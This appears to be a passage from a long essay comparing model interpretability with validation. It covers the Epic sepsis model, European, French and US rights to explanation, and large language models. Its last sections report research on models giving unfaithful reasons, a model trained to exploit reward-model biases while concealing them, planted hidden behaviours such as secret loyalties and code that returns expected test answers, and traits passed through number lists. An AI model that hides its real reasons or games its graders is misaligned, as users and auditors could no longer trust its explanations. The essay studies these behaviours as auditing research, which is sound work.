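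Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin replied that nobody had told the audience how the two figures were obtained or which patients they came from. Some invented figures show why this matters:

| | Routine tumours | Difficult tumours | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 deaths in 980 (1%) | 10 deaths in 20 (50%) | 20 deaths in 1,000 (2%) |
| Surgeon | 5 deaths in 500 (1%) | 145 deaths in 500 (29%) | 150 deaths in 1,000 (15%) |

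The robot's overall death rate is much lower only because it operated on hardly any difficult tumours. A patient with a routine tumour has no reason to prefer the robot, and a patient with a difficult one should choose the surgeon. However, this part of the reply is an argument for better validation, which London would accept. The patient needs the death rate for tumours like hers, and no explanation of the robot's reasoning would give her that.

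Their second objection is that the audience couldn't choose a robot that was both accurate and able to explain itself. The thought experiment assumes that accuracy and readability conflict, which is often false for data in tables and more plausible for images. If a readable robot did as well, the audience would have little reason to choose the opaque one. But if the figures came from comparable patients and no readable robot was nearly as accurate, the audience chose correctly.

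### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn of sepsis. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

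In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67 percent) of these cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

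Epic and the Michigan researchers used different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

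In a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, the model appeared accurate when the researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that its accuracy was 62 percent before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53 percent before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, and a warning based on that suspicion would add little to what doctors already thought.

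Validation found this failure without any help from explanations. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that the model was a logistic regression. Its rules were simple enough to read, but Epic kept them secret. The inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who saw that on a list could have asked how early a warning would be if it depended on treatment having started. Validation could also have missed the failure, since a test that used Epic's definition and included the late scores could have repeated Epic's good result. The Michigan team didn't need to know the model's rules, but they did need to know what the label recorded.

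### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted a newer international definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review) and replaced the weighted sum with a combination of many decision trees. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version is harder to read but performed better in all four systems, as London would expect. However, Epic changed too many things at once for us to attribute the improvement to the trees alone.

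It still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases began during that time. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

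Even for the new version, measured performance depends heavily on whether researchers score each patient or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first gave each patient one score, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences when an alert appears. The per-patient AUC was also lower for people over 69, at 0.75, so a model that is reliable for most patients may be much less reliable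 for the group with the most sepsis.

None of these figures show whether the alerts save lives. An Epic nursing director told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that one health system gave antibiotics almost an hour faster with the model and that its patients lived longer. London asks for this kind of evidence, though this example comes from the vendor. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, still describes the model's effect as difficult to evaluate.

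### Is a model like a drug?

Every hospital that buys a drug gets the same molecule that was tested in the trial. A hospital that buys a model may also get the same weights that were tested, but the model's inputs can mean something different there. If one hospital takes blood cultures from everybody with a fever and another only from patients who look very ill, an order for a culture is a much stronger sign of sepsis in the second. A model trained on data from the second hospital will raise too many alarms in the first.

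The original Epic model's performance varied a great deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7 percent of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. Differences in patients and in practice may explain some of this variation.

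Hospitals can adjust the second version to their own past patients, so the model can differ from one hospital to another. All four hospital systems in the 2026 study had adjusted it. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Using a model can also change the records by which people judge it. The newer definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics around the time the patient's organs deteriorate. Suppose that a model raises 1,000 alerts and 200 of the patients meet this definition. If the alerts lead doctors to test and treat another 50 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the number of correct alerts will rise to 250, although the model predicts no better than before.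 If early treatment instead protects the organs of 50 of the original 200, the number will fall to 150, although the alerts helped those patients as the hospital intended. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that changes in doctors' behaviour may have inflated their results, but sepsis rates stayed stable when the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely.

A drug's performance can also change. Antibiotics become less effective as bacteria grow resistant to them, and patients in ordinary clinics differ from those in trials, as London himself points out. So the comparison with drugs still holds, but it supports continuing to monitor a model in each place where people use it rather than relying on a single successful trial.

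### What validation and inspection would each catch

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps models from working in new settings or keeps clinicians from using them well. Defenders of validation can answer the first concern by proposing that each hospital test a model before using it, and again as the hospital's patients and routines change. The test can use scores that clinicians don't see, as Tuttle and colleagues did, so that no alert affects the outcomes. Such testing catches poor performance whatever the cause, including causes that nobody could recognise in the rules. It would have shown that the model for 15 eye diseases did much worse in a clinic than on its developers' own test images.

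But local tests miss any error that doesn't show up in their labels. The asthma pattern would have passed a local test in any hospital that sent asthma patients to intensive care. The newer definition of sepsis leaves out patients whom doctors never treated for it, so the 2026 results don't count the model's failures to warn about them. The problem is larger in lending and criminal justice, because the records contain no outcome for refused applicants or detained defendants.

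People who favour inspection can check directly whether a model depends on local practice. They can list its inputs and ask whether each records the patient's condition, like temperature, or a staff decision, like an order for antibiotics. The second Epic model has 66 features, few enough for a doctor to review. An engineer could then alter the suspicious ones and measure how much the predictions change, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the times of blood tests. This can expose a fault like the asthma pattern before any patient is harmed. But the hospital still has to test the model to find out how much the dependence matters, because a nurse's decision to check on a patient more often may be an excellent early sign of trouble.

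Inspection has its clearest advantage in rare cases. If a certain mistake affects a share p of patients, the chance that it never occurs among 10,000 test patients is

(1 − p)^10,000

which is about 5 percent when p is 3 in 10,000. A model could therefore pass the test without a single such mistake and still make 300 of them a year in a health system with a million patients. Even if a few did occur in the test, they would barely change its overall score. But a doctor reading the pneumonia model's age curve could see the predicted risk fall after 100, although the records included hardly anyone that old. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so its developers have to guess which rare patients might be at risk and collect enough of their records for a separate test.

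## What is a person affected by a decision owed?

Thorough testing shows a hospital how often its model is wrong, but not whether the model was wrong about a particular patient. Borrowers and benefits claimants have the same problem. People in this position mostly want an explanation so that they can contest the decision, correct a mistake in the records behind it, or find out how to get a different decision next time.

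These purposes require different information. Someone who suspects a mistake in her records needs to see the records, and someone who plans to apply again needs the part of the rule that counted against her. Someone who thinks the rule is unfair also needs the reasons for it, which may lie in how people built the model.

There is also a less practical reason to explain a decision. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes research by Tom Tyler, who found that people may accept a bad outcome more readily if the process treated them with respect. Selbst and Barocas agree that explanations have value in themselves, but they set this aside because it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide or how much accuracy to give up for it.

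### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to have a say in the rules, plan their conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks this matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, where officials have power over them and know more about the rules. For example, Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers, and those who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

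A right restricts what institutions may do, so anyone defending a right to explanation has to show that explanations protect people better than the alternatives and don't burden institutions too much. One alternative is to give people evidence that something may have gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint.

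Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to do with it. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is questionable. To contest the decision, she needs to know both the rule and the employer's reasons for using it.

People often don't need the details of their own case, however. The Australian government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when he claims benefits. His average is $1,000 for every fortnight, so the government wrongly concludes that he owes money. Once he knows the general rule, he can find the mistake and prove it with his payslips.

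To help people plan ahead, Vredenburgh wants lenders to go beyond counterfactuals about the model and combine their rules with general knowledge of what causes people to repay loans. Town B's lender could truthfully tell a renter that she would qualify if she owned a home, but buying one might not make her any better at repaying. Vredenburgh says that finding such causes "requires doing social science" and considers the burden acceptable. That seems optimistic, since the researchers who studied judges and mug shots couldn't establish a cause even after a long investigation.

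Cost also limits how detailed an explanation can be. A short one may be too inaccurate to use, but tailoring a full one to every applicant would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules and experts who help people apply it for free. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

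For opaque models, she suggests describing the rules of a simpler model whose outputs match. This is the weakest part of her proposal, because the simpler model may differ from the real one in the case a claimant wants to contest. She partly allows for this. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply.

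*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right, even when the explanation concerns a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh herself doesn't think explanations are enough. A claimant who knows why an agency refused her still needs an appeals process to get the decision reversed, though that process is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

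### A clear rule that makes no sense

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. It is nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't think of a sensible reason for them. Making a model readable solves only the first problem.

One of their examples, from an American credit-scoring system of around 1980, shows how strange even a readable rule can be. The system gave applicants these points for the time they had lived at their address:

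| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7 years 6 months | 39 again, for the first time since the first 6 months |

Anybody can look up an applicant's points, but it is hard to see why she should lose points for staying where she is and regain them years later. It is easy to invent a story for almost any pattern. In this case, the story might be that people who have just moved have recently passed a landlord's checks. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing, they found they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, which suggests that the story would have sounded just as convincing with the animals swapped.

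They argue that people who want readable models usually rely on intuition to decide whether a rule is justified. This worked for the pneumonia model because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, a doctor might not have known whether the pattern was a mistake or a discovery. Machine learning is valuable partly because it can find real patterns that nobody expected, and intuition is least helpful for judging those patterns.

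Some legal scholars would hold an institution liable if its model puts a protected group at a disadvantage and nobody can say why the model's inputs should matter. Selbst and Barocas reply with a hypothetical lawsuit. A lender uses social media data to predict default, and Black applicants sue because it refuses them more often. The lender's engineer knows that the data predict default but can't say why, so the lender would lose under the scholars' proposal. But suppose her team had tested the model with and without the data and found that including them reduced the racial gap. Forbidding the lender's use of the data would then make the gap larger.

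The court can find this out only if the team kept records. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the following:

- the aims they had and the constraints they worked under
- how these affected their choice of label, data and inputs, including the options they rejected
- how the institution turns the model's output into a decision

A lender can train a model to predict defaults or profits. One lender might refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent, while a credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could use an accurate model to find people in underserved communities and charge them more than their risk justifies, and nobody could discover this by reading the model.

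Knowledge of how developers built a model matters to the people it affects, although Lillicrap and Kording valued it mainly because it helps engineers change a system. A patient gains nothing from learning how gradient descent works, but the fault in the hospital risk score came from the developers' decision to predict cost instead of illness. An auditor with a record of that decision and the alternatives they considered would have known where to look.

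Selbst and Barocas discuss publishing such records as impact statements, or keeping them private until a regulator or court asks for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires private assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. Private records do little to help a refused borrower who can't afford to sue, and developers may write them with a future lawsuit in mind. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain impossible to evaluate even with good records. Still, people can use the records to learn why the developers chose this model over another, which they can't learn from the rules alone.

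### The phone customer's right to an explanation

European judges have had to decide how much of this people can demand. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned CK, the Austrian customer whom a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed her credit, told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, this information suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

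The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself, and in 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company still gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough, so CK took the city to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to list what CK needed. The list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the company's answer, the expert also wanted it to list scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

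The GDPR lets people give their point of view on a fully automated decision and contest it. The Court of Justice reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, and concluded that they have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result.

A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must enable the person to understand which of her data it used, even if the model is complicated. The court added that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

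In this judgment, "procedure" refers to how the company turned CK's data into a score, not to the learning procedure. The court said that if the two assessments did differ, the company must explain why. The word "actually" also makes it risky for an institution to describe a simple imitation of its model, since the imitation may have reached its answer in another way.

The judgment sets a lower standard for justification. Town B's lender could tell a refused renter that it would have approved her if she had owned a home, and a court might well accept that explanation. She could argue that renting is a poor reason to refuse anyone. But she wouldn't learn that the rule came from ten borrowers, or that a factory closure might explain the defaults. To find that out, she would need the kind of records Selbst and Barocas describe.

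Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. So even if CK never sees the formula, the authority or court can check whether the explanation she was given is true.

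This right covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. But a scoring company can be covered even when its client makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the client relies on it heavily.

### May a public agency use a model that changes its own rules?

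French senators raised a different problem in 2018, when they challenged a law that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. They used "algorithm" as lawyers do, to mean the formula that officials apply to a case. They objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so officials wouldn't know which rules had produced a decision. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the provision in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) but set strict conditions.

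An agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, outline how it works. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. This is stricter than the European judgment, which leaves a court to weigh the secret against the person's interest. If the person appeals, the agency must reconsider her case without relying on the algorithm alone. It also can't decide by algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

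The Conseil constitutionnel then answered the senators' objection by ruling that an agency must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The judges concluded that an agency can't use an algorithm as the only basis for an individual decision if the algorithm can revise the rules it applies without the agency's control and validation.

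Developers often train a model once and leave it unchanged until somebody decides to retrain it. The wording of the bar doesn't cover such a model, because it never revises its rules while in use. In Town B, the learning algorithm had finished before the first new applicant arrived. A public agency could retrain its model every year, provided that officials checked each new version before using it. But it couldn't let the model retrain every night and apply the new rules the next morning, because an official answering a complaint in June might then not know which rules had applied in March.

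But freezing a model isn't necessarily enough. An agency that freezes a neural network with millions of weights fully controls changes to it, but probably can't explain in detail how the network produced its result for a particular claimant. The judges also said that the law permits decisions only under rules and criteria that the agency has defined in advance. An official who reads a learned rule about renters and adopts it has arguably defined it, but it is much less clear that an official who approves a network because of its test score has defined the rules it uses.

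The judges didn't discuss this distinction, and a later court could accept a good test score as validation. That would be hard to reconcile with their reasoning, since they required control so that the agency could explain its decisions. On the more natural reading, the agency may use a frozen rule list but not a frozen model that nobody can explain.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

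American credit law applies to more decisions than the GDPR's right but requires less explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Selbst and Barocas note that the lender can't say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score. A sample form lists common reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

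The old residence rule shows how little such a notice may tell someone. Suppose an applicant has lived at the same address for two years, which earns her 27 points, and she misses the pass mark by 12. The lender can truthfully give "length of residence" as the reason. She will probably stay where she is and apply again later, but she would have to wait another five and a half years to gain those 12 points. If she moved house, she would gain them immediately.

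Choosing the principal reasons can also be arbitrary. In a hypothetical system that adds up points for eight facts, an applicant who misses the pass mark by one point could have qualified by improving on any of them. All eight are then equally good reasons, but the lender will usually name four at most. A lender with an opaque model also has to work out the reasons with a post-hoc method, and another method might rank them differently.

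Congress also meant the notices to discourage discrimination. They make it harder for a lender to hide a discriminatory reason, since it would have to lie. But an applicant sees only the reasons for her own refusal, so she can't tell whether the lender refuses one racial group more often than another.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular about complex algorithms. The Bureau said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and that they can't use a model's opacity as an excuse for not doing so. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

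The withdrawal didn't change the Act or the regulation. Both still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify the main reasons for a refusal still can't lawfully fill in the notice. But applicants have lost a public statement of how the regulator would read the law, and that loss may make enforcement less likely.

### The AI Act and its postponed rules

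Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the institution for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if a human made the final decision.

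Article 86 covers systems that include those for assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and estimating the risk of reoffending. It doesn't cover most medical models, because the Act generally classes them as high-risk under its rules for regulated products, to which the article doesn't apply. A refused borrower may therefore have a right to an explanation when a patient doesn't, although the article does cover emergency triage systems. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

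Amendments in 2026 moved the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, so the right to an explanation may already apply. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's proposed delay also covered the article that defines those systems. An institution could argue that it has no duty to explain until that definition takes effect.

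Even an institution that accepts the duty to explain may find it hard to fulfil. The postponed rules include the developer's duty to supply information about how to interpret the system's output, and the institution's duties to keep logs and to tell people that it is using such a system. Someone who doesn't know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask for an explanation. Article 86 will probably help few people before December 2027.

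The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording its rule on automated decisions to make clear that a company may use an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep their right to contest the result. The same proposal would let companies refuse requests for personal data, or charge for them, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies might use this to turn away people who ask for an explanation to challenge an automated refusal. But in CK's case the Court of Justice treated contesting the decision as the main purpose of the explanation, so companies would find it hard to call such a request an abuse.

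## Does the distinction hold for large language models?

A lender that has to explain a refusal could ask a large language model both to decide the application and to write the explanation. Developers train such a model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and then to follow instructions. The applicant would get reasons in fluent English, but those reasons are also output from the model, and they may be wrong about how it reached the decision.

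A large language model is as distinct from the learning algorithm that produced it as any other neural network is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how these models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The model's rules are harder to state. Town B's lender trained its model on ten borrowers, and that model only predicts default. A language model may never have trained on a lender's records, and the same weights can also screen job applicants and suggest diagnoses. How it treats a loan application depends partly on the instructions the lender types above it, so its rules are definite only for the model together with those instructions. Even then, nobody could list the rules, because the facts come as ordinary prose and any phrase might affect the output.

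People can know how a language model learned, which rules it follows, and what explanations of those rules it generates. The explanations are by far the easiest of the three to get.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's method with its own description of that method. They worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. To make it easier to read, they built an approximate copy in which 30 million features replace some of the network's units, and traced which features contributed to an answer. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

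| Step | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to one of the numbers | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Describe the sum | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed no sign of it. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Their explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions that people had written, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights.

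Whenever the model adds correctly, the method it described gives the same answer, so nobody could catch the discrepancy by checking correct sums. But the two methods would produce different mistakes. If the rough estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. Someone who believed the model's description would have no reason to expect that kind of error.

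There is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. The feature for "a 6 and a 9" was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the volume number and the journal's founding date together give the year of publication. The model predicted 1995, but when the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "a 9 and a 9", it predicted 1998.

Sometimes a model's stated reasons match the trace. Lindsey and colleagues described to a model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and said the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite,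 which fits a gallbladder problem.

In another test, the model made up the steps it stated. It was asked to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The trace showed that it divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine, in working that reads like any other calculation. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the working changed to match.

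### Reasons that leave out what changed the answer

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning, like an explanation written afterwards, can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, across six kinds of hint.

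Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did better than others but were not entirely faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A high faithfulness score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will be faithful in a different use.

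The most relevant test for high-stakes decisions is by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven language models decide whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Another model read 30 of the files for each task and proposed factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, the researchers wrote two versions of every file, one that emphasised it and one that played it down or removed it, and calculated

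effect = (files accepted only with the factor − files accepted only without it) / all files

A factor counted as an unstated bias if its effect was statistically significant and the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

In 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decisions differed within a pair. In one pair with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern when rejecting one version, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt when approving the other.

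Models also differed in which influences they left unstated. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points, usually without saying so, while the other six models cited Spanish too often for the researchers to count it as unstated. Some of the findings are uncertain, since a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero. The researchers also call any systematic shift a "bias", but preferring a Spanish speaker may be sensible for some jobs.

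A borrower would have trouble discovering any of this. Suppose an American lender copied the model's reasoning into the notice that Regulation B requires. The notice would list her debt, a believable reason, and she couldn't tell that a sentence about religion would have reversed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found the factor only by changing the file and checking whether the decision changed.

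Stated reasons are still useful to people checking a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an AI agent try to identify them. The more often a model mentioned its bias when acting on it, the more often an agent without access to the model's internals found the bias (correlation 0.79). But this means such an audit is weakest on biases that models don't mention.

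Better training may make a model's account of itself more reliable. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to report hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. They still regard such accounts as weak evidence, partly because rewording the question can produce a contradictory answer. They recommend using the accounts to form hypotheses, then testing each hypothesis by changing the factor named in the account.

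### Who found the hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues compared different kinds of access by giving a model a hidden aim and challenging four teams to find it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the training data included fictional research about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of the fictional biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

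The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to exploit other biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to please reward models. Since it had learned not to mention the biases, the model was unlikely to reveal its aims when asked.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams looked for suspicious features inside the network, tried to get revealing answers from the model, and searched the training data. The result is good evidence that access matters, but the three teams had the weights and the data together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents that described the biases in plain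 English.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined this model's internals. One feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one when they removed the conversation format from the same text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would add an extra verse after a poem from about 48 to 12 percent. An auditor with only the training documents would have known that the model was trained on descriptions of these biases, but would have needed to test the trained model to show that it acted on them.

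*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent investigated the models without access to their training data. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The figure rose to 58.0 percent with the most successful tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. None of the tools that used the network's internals did as well, and one that altered the network to make its answers more honest reduced the figure to 22.3 percent.

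The agent sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might do better with the same tools. However, faults that arise on their own may be harder to find than these results suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which may make them easier to detect inside a network.

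Generating plain text worked very well on models that had learned the behaviour researchers planted from documents about it, with a success rate of up to 86.6 percent. It gave much smaller gains on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. An auditor who knows how a model was trained therefore has a better idea of which tool to try, even without seeing the training data.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

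In the game run by Marks and colleagues, someone who read all the training data would have come across the biases. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this isn't always so. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers.
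3. They train a "student" model on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite, even though its training data contained only entries like "845, 778, 982". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this happened even after a filter removed between 23 and 38 percent of the number data. The trait also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

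Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for students that start from the same weights as their teacher. An invented model with three weights, a, b and c, all starting at zero, illustrates it. Its answer to number questions is a + b, and its preference for cats is a + c. If training the teacher to like cats raises a and c to 0.1 each, its preference for cats rises to 0.2, and its answer to number questions also rises, from 0 to 0.1, because both depend on a.

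The student starts at zero and learns to answer 0.1 to number questions. Gradient descent corrects a and b equally, so both end at 0.05. The student's liking for cats is now 0.05, although it trained only on numbers. If it had used entirely separate weights for numbers and cats, its liking for cats would have stayed at zero.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let g(x) list how fast the output for example x changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its rate. With a squared loss, the student's first step overlaps with Δ by an amount proportional to

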